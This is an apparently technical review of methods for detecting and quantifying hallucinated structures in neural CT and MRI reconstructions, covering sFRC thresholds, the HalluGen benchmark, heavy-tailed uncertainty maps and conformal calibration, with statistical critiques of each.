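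The flag rate also depends on the threshold. Kc and colleagues tested PAIL, a recent unrolled network that reconstructs CT scans from only 36 viewing angles. With the usual settings, sFRC flagged nothing. With a hallucination threshold of 0.50 and smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed that these included bowel anomalies and spurious dark bands. A developer who stopped after the first setting could have reported zero hallucinations. The researchers propose plotting the flag rate against the threshold, similar to the curve of sensitivity against false alarms for a diagnostic test. Readers could then see how the choice of threshold affects the result, but nobody has yet validated the curve against expert judgements.

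The five CT slices used for tuning came from the test scan itself, so the test shows little about how well the thresholds transfer to other patients. In MRI, the match between sFRC and the null-space maps is weak evidence that either is correct, since the researchers had tuned one to agree with the other. Both methods also missed an error that distorted sulci and thickened grey matter in one region. The null-space map missed a sulcus that the U-Net had removed, and sFRC missed damage to the fornices, two bundles of nerve fibres, in an image made with the hand-written prior.

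FRC also fails to detect a change in the overall strength of the values in a ring, because the denominator in its formula cancels the change. If the output's values are 1.5 and 2 instead of 3 and 4, the correlation is still exactly 1. A lesion on a uniform background could therefore lose half its contrast and still pass, and fading is one of the errors that doctors have seen in accelerated scans. A tester should also measure the contrast of known lesions directly.

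### Testing the detectors with made-up errors

To find out how many errors a score misses, a tester needs images in which someone has marked every error. Experts find this hard. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) had two experts mark hallucinated patches in 50 images. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.30, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

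HalluGen avoids the problem by creating hallucinations in known places. It starts with a diffusion model that restores a degraded brain MRI image, correcting the image towards the measurement after each step. HalluGen reverses this correction inside one to three small patches, which pushes them away from the measurement. The diffusion model still pulls the patches towards realistic anatomy, so they end up plausible but wrong. To make a hallucination that fits the measurement, HalluGen keeps the correction and instead pushes the patch away from the true image, both in pixel values and in the features that a pretrained vision network extracts.

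The dataset has 4,350 images. Each of its 1,450 brain slices has one clean version and one version with each kind of hallucination. Two experts who tried to tell hallucinated images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

Kim and colleagues then tested existing scores. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a random hallucinated image scores worse than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column covers 300 hand-labelled real outputs from three restoration networks.

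| Score | Contradicts the measurement | Fits the measurement | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS (features learned from photographs) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

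PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS performed close to chance. MS-SSIM did well on hallucinations that contradict the measurement, but it did worse than chance when the hallucination fitted the measurement, scoring the hallucinated image higher 79% of the time.

Kim and colleagues' own score, SHAFE, compares the features of each patch with those of the reference and gives the worst patches most of the weight. Suppose 99 patches differ from the reference by 0.1 and one differs by 0.9. The plain average is 0.11, barely above the 0.10 it would be without the bad patch. SHAFE weights each patch by exp(difference/τ), which gives 0.87 when τ = 0.1.

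The comparison favours SHAFE somewhat, because HalluGen makes some of its errors by pushing features away from the truth and SHAFE measures differences in features. On the real outputs, which are a fairer test, the DINOv3 version still did well, but the ResNet50 version fell to 0.58, the same as PSNR. Even the best version would rank about one pair in five in the wrong order. HalluGen also has trouble creating errors in smooth tissue and can't produce a particular kind of lesion on request, so a good result on it is weak evidence of performance on, for example, small metastases.

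*CHEM* looks for errors in wavelet coefficients, which each describe detail of one size and direction at one place. A false edge concentrates in a few coefficients, while noise spreads over all of them, so the edge stands out more than in pixel values. For each coefficient, CHEM sets an interval around the network's value, wide enough to contain the true value in 99% of held-out images, and scores how far the true value falls outside it. A network with larger errors gets wider intervals, so the score reflects the size of its rare misses and has to be read together with the network's accuracy. In tests on galaxy images and everyday photographs, models of similar accuracy differed in how much they hallucinated, but nobody has yet shown this for medical scans.

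### Designing the test set

The test set should cover the kinds of change that preceded known failures: a different scanner maker, reconstruction filter, age group or disease, metal from earlier surgery, and the highest acceleration factor the hospital plans to use. It helps to change one thing at a time, as Kc and colleagues did with the CT filter, so that the cause of any rise in errors is clear. The test should exclude patients used for tuning, and the tester should fix the thresholds before seeing the results. The tester should also run the same test on the hospital's current method. Some patients should have a second full scan put through the test as well, because sFRC flagged 1% of MRI patches even when no data were missing.

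If one patient in 50 has a lesion, a tester would have to scan about 15,000 patients to find 300 cases. For lesions this rare, the tester can instead insert them into reference images. This has to happen before the simulated measurement, because otherwise the raw data contain no trace of the lesion. Running the network on each patient's data with and without the lesion shows whether it erases the lesion or draws one where there is none. The inserted lesions should range down to the smallest and faintest that would change treatment, and the test should include some real lesions to check the simulation.

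The detector can also be tested on scans with known changes. Kachelrieß removed labelled liver vessels, lung cancers and brain tumours from scans and checked which scores got worse. Removing a tenth of the labelled structures altered only 0.007% to 0.03% of the voxels.

Experts then need to review what the detector flags and a random sample of what it doesn't. Xia and colleagues warn that even experienced readers can be misled without the reference scan, and suggest that reviewers draw a box around each suspected hallucination, describe it in a few words and rate its severity. The two experts in the HalluGen study agreed poorly, so at least two people should review each case independently.

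Xia and colleagues call the right number of cases an open problem, but simple statistics give a minimum. If the true hallucination rate is p per patient, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A test with no hallucinations in 300 patients therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A few failures raise the number of patients required:

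| Patients with a hallucination | To show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 126 | 630 | 6,300 |

These numbers apply to each group separately. If 15 of the 300 patients are children and none of their images contains a hallucination, the hallucination rate in children could still be as high as 18%.

Patches from one patient share the same anatomy, scanner and settings, so testing more patches can't substitute for testing more patients. A standard correction divides the number of patches by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patches per patient and ρ is the correlation between patches from the same patient. With 1,000 patches from each of 10 patients and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 patches are equivalent to about 99 independent ones. The 12,032 CT patches in the sFRC test came from a single patient, so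 the sample size for a claim about patients in general is one.

The rule also assumes that the test catches every hallucination. If the detector and reviewers find only 75 of 100 inserted errors, the bound becomes 3/(0.75 × n). A clean result in 300 patients then shows a rate below about 1.3%, and the tester needs 400 patients to bring the bound back to 1%. This correction assumes that real hallucinations are as easy to find as the inserted ones.

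## Predicting the error at each pixel with heavy-tailed residual models

Tests against reference scans show how often a network makes mistakes, but a radiologist reading a new scan needs to know whether and where that image is wrong. Some developers therefore train the network to predict the size of its own error at every pixel and display the predictions as an uncertainty map beside the image. Training requires reference scans because the network learns from its residuals, the differences between its values and the true ones. After training, it needs only the patient's scan.

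### From one variance to a variance at every pixel

Ordinary squared-error training already assumes something about the residuals. If they follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood of a residual ε is, apart from a constant,

ε² / 2σ² + log σ

The Gaussian negative log-likelihood is higher when the residual ε is less likely under the distribution. If σ is fixed and the same for all pixels, only ε² can vary, so minimising the negative log-likelihood is the same as minimising squared error. The network then cannot predict larger errors at the edge of a bone than in the middle of the liver.

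If the network also outputs σ for each pixel, the same formula trains it to predict a suitable σ. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the network is wrong by 0.1. The loss is 8.6 for σ = 0.02, −1.8 for σ = 0.1 and −0.7 for σ = 0.5, so a σ that is five times too small raises the loss far more than one that is five times too large. The predicted σ can only reflect how large the network's errors usually were on similar inputs, not its actual error on a new patient.

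In the two-pixel world where one patient in ten has the lesion, the network returns (5.4, 4.6) with σ = 1.2 at both pixels, which is the correct standard deviation. The lesion's true value of 9 is three standard deviations above 5.4. A Gaussian predicts errors that large in about one patient in 370, but they occur in one in ten. Even with the correct σ, a distribution with the wrong shape can make a lesion look much less likely than it is.

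Letting σ vary can also make the image worse. The loss pulls a pixel towards its true value with strength ε/σ², so raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the pull 25 times weaker. In *PULSE*, Sizemore and Liang (2026) cite work by Seitzer and colleagues on networks that lower their loss by inflating σ instead of improving the prediction.

### The generalized Gaussian

The generalized Gaussian distribution adds a parameter for the shape. Its density is

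p(ε) = β / (2αΓ(1/β)) · exp(−(|ε|/α)^β)

The scale α sets the width, and the shape β sets how quickly large errors become improbable. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant log 2 gives the training loss for one pixel:

(|ε|/α)^β − log(β/α) + log Γ(1/β)

At β = 2 the distribution is a Gaussian, and the loss is squared error with an adjustable width. At β = 1 it is a Laplace distribution, and the loss becomes |ε|/α + log α, an L1 loss with an adjustable width. Below 1, the tails are heavier still. The network now has three outputs per pixel (the image value, α and β), and the variance follows without any sampling:

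σ² = α² Γ(3/β) / Γ(1/β)

The ratio of gamma functions is 1/2 at β = 2, 2 at β = 1 and 120 at β = 0.5. For the same α, σ is therefore about 15 times larger at β = 0.5 than at β = 2, so a map of α alone can be very misleading. The table applies each shape to a 320 × 320 pixel image, assuming σ is correct at every pixel.

| Shape | σ | Errors smaller than σ | Pixels expected beyond 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|
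| β = 2 (Gaussian) | 0.71α | 68% | about 6 |
| β = 1 (Laplace) | 1.41α | 76% | about 360 |
| β = 0.5 | 10.95α | 84% | about 1,040 |

A heavy-tailed model predicts more very small errors and more very large ones than a Gaussian does. A tester can check the shape of the predicted distribution by dividing each error in the test scans by its predicted σ and counting the results beyond 4. If a network with a Gaussian output has 300 such pixels per image instead of the predicted 6, it badly understates the chance of a large error.

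### How resistance to outliers can hide a lesion

Developers also choose heavy tails to limit the effect of corrupted training images. For a residual ε, the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted pixel value has a magnitude proportional to |ε|^(β−1). When the residual grows tenfold, the gradient grows tenfold at β = 2, stays the same at β = 1 and falls to about a third at β = 0.5. This helps if the large residual comes from patient movement or misaligned scans. But a rare lesion that the network fails to reproduce also leaves a large residual, so heavy tails reduce its influence on training just as they do for an artifact.

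Suppose the developer of the two-pixel network fixes β at 1. The median minimizes the L1 loss, so the network returns (5, 5) and even the faint smear of the lesion disappears. The best α is the average absolute error, 0.4, which gives σ = 0.57, less than half the true root-mean-square error of 1.26. The lesion is now seven standard deviations from the prediction, and the Laplace distribution predicts an error at least that large in about one patient in 22,000. The heavier-tailed model therefore gives a weaker warning than the Gaussian model. Real residuals are spread more smoothly than in this example, but a developer who adopts a robust loss should check that the network still reproduces rare lesions.

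### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

The predicted α and β describe data (aleatoric) uncertainty, the error that remains even for a well-trained network because of noise or missing measurements. Model (epistemic) uncertainty arises because the training scans included too few examples of some kind of input. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) combines the two in one network and warns that data uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

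Dropout estimates model uncertainty by running the same scan perhaps 50 times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and measuring how much the outputs vary. An ensemble instead compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. The total variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance between outputs. If five networks return 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, each with a predicted σ of 0.03, the average predicted variance is 0.0009 and the variance between outputs is 0.0002. The total is 0.0011, for a combined σ of 0.033.

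Reinhold, He and colleagues (2020), in *Finding novelty with uncertainty*, used both model uncertainty and data uncertainty to look for disease. They trained a U-Net to generate MRI images from the CT scans of 45 healthy people, then divided the model uncertainty by the data uncertainty at each voxel. This suppresses regions that are hard to generate in everyone, so the regions that remain should be unfamiliar to the model. In CT scans of five other healthy people, the ratio highlighted completely black blocks that the researchers had inserted, but these measured about 28 × 28 × 40 mm, and no reader would have missed them. The researchers had only one patient with real disease, and no outline of the diseased area to score the map against.

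Agreement between networks is limited evidence of accuracy, because their spread does not include the error they share. At any pixel, the average squared error of an ensemble's members equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance between them. If the true value is 5 and five networks return values between 7.9 and 8.1, their spread is below 0.1 although all of them are wrong by about 3. In *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both terms for CT scans reconstructed from only 25 angles. Inside the scanned object, a median of 89% of the squared error was common to all five reconstructions and therefore absent from their spread. The method in that study fits each scan separately instead of learning from other patients. Networks trained on the same scans also share a prior, which is another possible source of shared error.

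The null space sets a stricter limit. Everything the network outputs, including α, β and the variation under dropout, depends on its input. If a lesion leaves no trace in the measurements, patients with and without it get the same uncertainty map. The map can still be useful if the training scans included such lesions, since it can then show high uncertainty for both. But a network trained only on healthy patients in the two-pixel world never made an error during training, so it returns (5, 5) with σ close to zero for every patient.

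### UP-GAN and the noise experiment

Much of the work on generalized Gaussian residuals in medical images originated with Uddeshya Upadhyay and several groups of co-authors. *Uncertainty-Guided Progressive GANs for Medical Image Translation* (Upadhyay, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented UP-GAN, a chain of three GANs. Each GAN multiplies its output image by its uncertainty map and passes the result to the next, along with the original input, so that the next GAN focuses on the uncertain areas. One test generated CT images of the head from PET scans, using 49 patients split into 29 for training, 5 for validation and 15 for testing.

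The uncertainty map clearly improved image quality. The average SSIM was 0.95 with the map and 0.87 without it, and PSNR rose from 25.4 to 28.9 dB. MedGAN, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 0.90 and 27.1 dB. UP-GAN's advantage was smaller for MRI at an acceleration factor of 12.5, where its PSNR was below MedGAN's (29.4 against 29.7 dB).

None of these scores tests the map itself. A map whose values were all ten times too small would guide the next network equally well, because UP-GAN divides the map by its sum before using it. The researchers show that uncertainty was high in the nasal cavity and inner ear, where fine bone is hard to draw, but did not test whether errors were as large as predicted (calibration). With 29 training patients, the predicted errors could easily be too small, since a network usually makes smaller errors on scans it has trained on than on new ones.

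Upadhyay, Sudarshan and Awate (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware GAN with Adaptive Loss for Robust MRI Image Enhancement*, trained one network to reconstruct MRI from 30% of k-space and another to turn T1 images into T2 images. They tested the networks on scans with more noise added than in training. At the highest noise level, their reconstructions kept more structure than those of a standard U-Net and a conditional GAN, both of which produced artifacts. They also published the average α and β, which give an implied σ. The last column converts PSNR into a root-mean-square error, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1.

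| Task | Noise | Mean α | Mean β | Implied σ | PSNR | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | As in training | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.034 | 31.2 dB | 0.027 |
| Reconstruction | Highest | 0.006 | 0.57 | 0.038 | 28.0 dB | 0.040 |
| T1 to T2 | As in training | 0.012 | 1.12 | 0.014 | 26.2 dB | 0.049 |
| T1 to T2 | Highest | 0.011 | 0.91 | 0.018 | 24.4 dB | 0.061 |

In reconstruction, α fell as the noise rose, which on its own would suggest a more confident network. But β also fell, which outweighed the change in α and raised the implied σ by about 10%. The actual error rose by about 45%. Because the published values are rounded, the true change in σ could be anything from an 11% fall to a 37% rise, but even a 37% rise is smaller than the rise in error. In the T1-to-T2 task, σ grew by about 29% and the error by 23%, a much closer match, but σ was less than a third of the error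 at both noise levels.

These figures raise doubts about calibration but don't settle the question. A σ computed from average α and β is not the average σ, and a few pixels with very low β could raise the real average considerably. The published α and β also exclude the model uncertainty, which the researchers estimated with 50 dropout runs and added to the map.

Their evidence for the maps is that images with higher average uncertainty also had higher average error, but they pooled all noise levels in this comparison. Noisier scans have larger errors, so a network that only detected noise would produce the same correlation. The correlation therefore does not show that the maps can identify which of two equally noisy images has the larger error, or which part of an image is wrong.

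### The test with added lesions

The same paper includes a test much closer to the problem of fabricated structure. The T1-to-T2 network was trained only on healthy brains. The researchers added the same artificial lesions to the T1 images and the T2 reference images, using tumour outlines from another dataset. As expected, the network reproduced the lesions poorly. In all the slices examined, β was markedly lower inside the lesion than elsewhere, meaning the network predicted heavy-tailed errors there. This is the best evidence in this early work that the shape parameter can respond to unfamiliar anatomy.

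However, the lesion was visible in the input, so the network only had to respond to an unusual feature there. The test doesn't cover lesions that the measurements miss, or lesions that the network draws in a healthy patient, where nothing in the input looks unusual.

The final figure makes the map look better than it is. Upadhyay, Sudarshan and Awate multiplied the uncertainty map by a mask that kept only pixels with a true error above 0.17. After this step, any map, even one with the same value everywhere, would highlight exactly the pixels with large errors. A hospital cannot make the mask, because it requires the true image. The unmasked map was also bright along the skull and the folds of the brain, so a radiologist would have to pick out the lesion from many other bright areas. A fairer test would apply a threshold to the uncertainty map itself and report how many lesions it detects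 and how much healthy tissue it flags.

### Uncertainty without paired scans

CycleGAN has no true target image to compare its output with, so *Uncertainty-aware Generalized Adaptive CycleGAN* (Upadhyay, Chen and Akata, 2021) applies the generalized Gaussian to the cycle error, the difference between an image and its reconstruction after translation there and back. The usual L1 cycle loss is the special case in which α and β are both 1 at every pixel. On T1-to-T2 translation, SSIM was 0.89 with predicted α and β, 0.79 with a fixed Laplace distribution and 0.78 with a fixed Gaussian. At the highest noise level the scores were much closer, at 0.58, 0.55 and 0.55.

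The fixed versions in this comparison had the same width at every pixel, so the improvement could come from letting the width vary, which a Gaussian can also do, rather than from heavy tails. The paper also tested networks trained on people under 45 on older people, and networks trained on lighter people on heavier ones. The new method produced the most accurate images in both cases, but the paper doesn't report whether its uncertainty rose for the unfamiliar group. The later version, *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency* (Upadhyay, Chen and Akata, 2021), left inputs with stronger anomalies to future work.

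An uncertainty map trained on cycle error also predicts the wrong quantity. When CycleGAN hides a tumour in faint pixel patterns, the cycle error stays low, so the predicted uncertainty can be low too. *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026), a study of virtual tissue stains, states this limit. Its real stained images come from different tissue slices, so the true error cannot be measured, and it describes its results only as calibration against cycle error.

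### Smoothing the shape map

A little noise in the input can make these maps speckled and hard to read. In *Uncertainty-Aware Regularization for Image-to-Image Translation*, Vats, Farup and colleagues (2024) produced cleaner maps by penalising differences between neighbouring values of β, since neighbouring pixels should usually have similar residuals. Their penalty, total variation, sums the size of these differences over the image, and it penalises a few sharp edges less than many small fluctuations.

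They tested the method on images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. The network had to imitate a colour enhancement that makes abnormal tissue easier to see. When the researchers painted circles and rings onto the input images, the regularised network marked them as uncertain, but the version without the penalty, which followed UP-GAN's approach, often did not. This is an important negative result for the original method, because the unfamiliar shapes were plainly visible in the input and the method had seemed to pass the same kind of test with added lesions.

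The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Viewing software computes the colour enhancement from the ordinary image, so no information is missing and each input has one correct output. Accelerated scans and PET images generated from MRI are much harder cases. Vats and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure coverage or calibration. The penalty had a weight of only 10⁻¹². If neighbouring values of β differ by 0.1 on average, the penalty for a whole 490 × 490 image adds about 0.00000002 to the loss, while the likelihood term has a weight of 0.0001. Unless β varied enormously, so weak a penalty seems unlikely to have changed the map, and differences between training runs might explain part of the result.

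A stronger total variation penalty could hide small lesions, because the penalty grows with the boundary of an unusual patch, while the evidence for the patch grows with its area. A 4 × 4 pixel patch has 16 boundary edges for 16 pixels, and a 40 × 40 patch has 160 for 1,600, so the penalty per pixel is ten times larger for the small patch. The researchers found that a weight of 0.0001 made the β values too similar everywhere.

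### A false lesion is a patch, not a set of pixels

The generalized Gaussian models described so far treat the residuals at different pixels as independent once α and β are given. This is roughly true of sensor noise, but the errors in a false lesion are correlated because the network makes all the lesion's pixels too bright together.

Suppose a region of 100 pixels has σ = 0.05 at each one. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average brightness of the region has an uncertainty of 0.005. If they are perfectly correlated, the uncertainty stays at 0.05. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of pixels, it is 0.036. A doctor who judges whether a lesion is real looks at the whole region, so a calculation that assumes independence could understate the relevant uncertainty by a factor of seven to ten. Changing β does not correct this, because β describes how large the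 error at a single pixel can be and does not account for correlation between pixels.

Upadhyay, Chen and Akata acknowledge the assumption but conclude that the network has learned how neighbouring pixels are related, because their α and β maps show clear anatomical structure. That structure shows only that neighbouring pixels have errors of similar typical size. Two pixels can have the same σ whether their errors always agree, always cancel or are unrelated, and the map looks the same in each case. Comparing several complete generated images can show errors that vary together, provided the images really differ.

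### What later evaluations found

*BayesCap* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2022) did measure calibration. BayesCap is a second network that attaches to an already trained one and predicts α and β without changing that network's output, so it would suit a product that a hospital cannot retrain. It trains three to five times faster than a network that learns its uncertainty from scratch, and the paper reports better calibration than the alternatives on tasks that include T1-to-T2 translation. But its only input is the first network's output image. If the first network erases a lesion that was visible in the scan, BayesCap cannot detect the loss and can only estimate whether images of that kind tend to be wrong there.

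PULSE, Sizemore and Liang's method, uses a Beta distribution, which cannot go outside the range of valid pixel values. They tested it on CT scans of one patient at a quarter of the normal dose. In soft tissue and bone, its 90% intervals contained the true value at 90.3% of pixels. Over the whole image, coverage was only 71.2%, because the intervals for the air around the patient were so narrow that tiny rounding errors fell outside them.

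PULSE's large apparent advantage over a Gaussian model in the same test shows little about the two distributions, because the Gaussian code did not let σ fall below 0.030, or about 42 HU, and 99.3% of the tissue pixels were at that limit. The Gaussian model's map was therefore nearly uniform regardless of what the network had learned. The test did not include a generalized Gaussian. Sizemore and Liang also acknowledge that PULSE treats pixels as independent, leaves out model uncertainty and was not designed to flag scans from unfamiliar scanners.

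The correlation between predicted uncertainty and true error can vary greatly with the region evaluated. Zhao and colleagues ranked the voxels of 15 CT volumes by uncertainty and by true error, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For all three kinds of uncertainty map they tried, it was about 0.85 over the whole volume but only 0.11 to 0.20 inside the scanned object. Empty air has both low error and low uncertainty, so a map can score well just by separating air from tissue. None of the three maps used a generalized Gaussian, but the same problem can affect any map evaluated on whole images, so researchers should state which region their published correlations cover.

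Zhao and colleagues did better by training a separate model to predict the error directly from the uncertainty map, the local image, the mismatch with the raw data and comparisons with three older reconstruction methods. In eight human CT scans, the predictions of a version trained partly on other human scans had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual error inside the body, compared with 0.07 for the uncertainty map alone. The X-ray measurements were simulated, and the researchers did not test whether the predictions help readers find false or missing lesions.

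A map that is well calibrated at one hospital may not be at another. *Multi-modal MRI Translation via Evidential Regression and Distribution Calibration* (2024) describes a correction that uses a small set of local scans. If only 70% of the true values in those scans fall below the network's predicted 90th percentile, the method relabels that prediction as the 70th percentile. This corrects calibration on average over the local pixels, most of which are ordinary tissue, so the intervals can still be far too narrow inside a lesion.

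## Calibrating uncertainty maps with conformal prediction

An uncertainty map can rank pixels correctly by uncertainty and still have the wrong scale. Suppose every predicted error is half its proper size. The map looks the same once the viewing software rescales the colours, but if the errors are Gaussian, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contain only 59%. Conformal prediction corrects the scale using held-out scans that have references. Unlike the residual models in the previous section, it assumes no particular shape for the error distribution.

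Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, adapted the method to networks that output whole images. They tested it on knee MRI at an acceleration factor of 4 and on two kinds of microscope image.

### Predicting a range and widening it

The network first learns to predict a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. For a 90% interval, these are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the values the pixel could have. The training loss for a percentile τ is called the pinball loss. If y is the true value and q the prediction, the loss is

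τ(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

At τ = 0.95, the loss for a prediction that is too low is 19 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. Training therefore raises q until about 5% of the true values lie above it.

In the two-pixel example where one patient in ten has the lesion, the first pixel is 9 for those patients and 5 for everyone else. Predicting 9 as the 95th percentile gives an average quantile loss of 0.18, compared with 0.38 for predicting 5, so the interval runs from 5 to 9 and includes the lesion. If only one patient in 100 has the lesion, the average loss is 0.20 for predicting 9 and 0.04 for predicting 5. The interval then shrinks to the single value 5, which is correct for the 99% of patients without a lesion but wrong for every patient with one.

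Real networks predict these percentiles imperfectly, so the second stage adjusts the intervals:

1. Choose α, the share of pixels that may fall outside their intervals, and δ, the acceptable chance of an unlucky calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues set both to 0.1.
2. On the held-out scans, multiply the distance from the predicted value to each bound by a large factor λ.
3. Count the share of true pixel values outside the intervals and add a safety margin of √(log(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of calibration images.
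4. Lower λ in small steps until this sum exceeds α, then go back one step.

The knee test used 3,474 slices for calibration. With this formula the margin is 0.018, so the intervals must contain 91.8% of the calibration pixels to support a claim of 90%. The experiments used a tighter bound, which needs a smaller margin.

Conformal calibration guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration scans, the intervals will miss on average no more than a share α of the pixels in new scans from the same source. This holds however bad the network is, because a bad network gets wide intervals. But the guarantee only limits the average across scans. With α = 10%, for example, it still holds if the intervals miss 5% of the pixels in 90 scans and 55% in the other 10, since the average is 10%.

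The requirement is also an average over pixels. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that intervals can meet it while systematically missing the hardest pixels, so they also compared miss rates for narrow and wide intervals. Of the four methods they tried, including a Gaussian at each pixel, quantile regression did best on this check in MRI and had the narrowest intervals.

### The fastMRI brain and knee results

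Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, added such intervals to E2E-VarNet, an existing unrolled reconstruction network. They left the network unchanged and trained two U-Nets to predict the lower and upper bounds from its output image. For the brain, they used 4,469 fastMRI scans for training, 689 for calibration and 558 for testing. For the knee, the numbers were 973, 50 and 99. They compared this quantile method with a simpler method that predicts the magnitude of the residual directly.

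| Scans | Acceleration | λ, quantile method | Correlation with true error, quantile method | Correlation, residual magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 2x | 1.31 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Brain | 4x | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Brain | 6x | 1.59 | 0.92 | not tested |
| Brain | 8x | 1.74 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brain | 10x | 1.87 | 0.90 | not tested |
| Knee | 4x | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Knee | 6x | 1.68 | 0.82 | not tested |

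Every λ is above 1, so the raw intervals were too narrow. The gap grew with acceleration, so an uncalibrated map would have been most overconfident where the network had to fill in the most missing data. λ barely depended on the number of calibration scans. At 6x, it was 1.63 with half of the brain calibration set and 1.58 with a quarter.

However, the correlations do not test the calibration. Calibration multiplies the whole map by one number, which leaves a correlation unchanged, so the raw maps would have scored the same. For the same reason, the small knee calibration set cannot explain the residual-magnitude method's 0.24, although the paper suggests it does. The smaller knee training set is a more likely cause. The paper doesn't report how many pixels in the test scans fell inside their intervals, which would test the calibration directly. It also gives α as 90%, which by its own definition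 would allow 90% of pixels to fall outside their intervals. The 90% is presumably the intended coverage.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues blurred both the uncertainty map and the error map before comparing them. Without blurring, the correlation for the brain fell from about 0.9 to 0.39. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the actual error at a pixel is partly random. Correlations within small patches of the blurred brain images averaged 0.96 at 4x. This suggests that the high correlation does not come only from the contrast between the head and the empty background, which inflated the whole-volume figures in Zhao and colleagues' study.

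Predicted uncertainty also rose markedly around unfamiliar content, a bright artificial lesion that the researchers added to brain images at 6x. In several patients with real disease, the most uncertain regions coincided with the lesions. A torn meniscus in one knee had low uncertainty. This is correct, because the maps show expected error and the network had reconstructed the tear well.

But the artificial lesion was easy to see in the image that the two U-Nets received. Like BayesCap, the U-Nets have no other input, so they cannot distinguish a false vessel from a real one that looks the same. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unreliable if the network produces "confidently wrong reconstructions", which include convincing hallucinations.

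### A hallucination inside a high-uncertainty region

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUTCC*, trained one network that can predict any percentile. They calibrate it by changing which percentiles they request instead of multiplying the interval widths by λ. For MRI, requesting the 3.8th and 95.7th percentiles gave the required 90% coverage. Changing the percentiles can widen the interval by a different amount at each pixel, but the MRI intervals were only 0.45% to 2.78% narrower than with the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues at acceleration factors from 4 to 16. When Ye and colleagues instead applied a single λ to their own network's 5th and 95th percentiles, the MRI intervals became slightly narrower still.

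On MRI test scans, the average share of pixels that fell outside their predicted intervals matched the target to the nearest per cent, for targets of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

In one accelerated MRI scan, both QUTCC and the earlier method drew a feature that the reference lacks. It lay in a region that both uncertainty maps marked as highly uncertain, and the paper's appendix shows more examples. A radiologist with the map would have had a reason to doubt the feature, which the image alone did not give. But these images were selected, and the paper doesn't count the hallucinations in low-uncertainty regions or the high-uncertainty regions where the image was right. If a map marks a fifth of the image as highly uncertain, a fifth of randomly placed false structures will land there. Ye and colleagues write only that the maps help "in some cases", and they warn that the network may predict low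 uncertainty for rare events or unfamiliar data.

### How a whole lesion can escape the guarantee

A 320 × 320 knee slice has 102,400 pixels. At 90% coverage, 10,240 of them may fall outside their intervals, and a 10 × 10 pixel lesion has only 100. The network could erase or invent a lesion of this size, putting all 100 pixels outside their intervals, and the slice would still be far below the limit. Raising coverage to 99.9% would not solve the problem, because 102 pixels could still fall outside.

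Easy pixels raise the average coverage, so coverage in the anatomy can fall below the target. If 40% of an image is empty background and the intervals there are always right, the intervals in the anatomy need to be right only about 83% of the time for overall coverage to reach 90%.

A high correlation between an uncertainty map and the true error does not show that the map catches false structures. Suppose the correlation is 0.91, and the network then adds a 100-pixel false lesion whose errors are five standard deviations above the average error in the slice. If the map shows average uncertainty there, the correlation drops only to 0.90.

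### Guarantees for organs, lesions and diagnoses

One response is to calibrate each organ separately. *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography* (Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam, 2025) used a segmentation program to outline nine structures in abdominal CT. When calibrated on the whole scan, every method reached 90% coverage by covering too much of the background and too little of the organs. Calibrating each organ to 90% removed this imbalance, but for denoising on one dataset it widened the average interval from 8.72% to 11.84% of the displayed range (roughly 37 to 50 HU). Each calibration used 512 scans.

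This still doesn't guarantee that the intervals cover a lesion. If the liver fills 10,000 pixels of a slice, 1,000 of them may fall outside their intervals, enough for ten lesions of 100 pixels each. The program that draws the organ outlines can also make mistakes, and it draws them on the network's own output.

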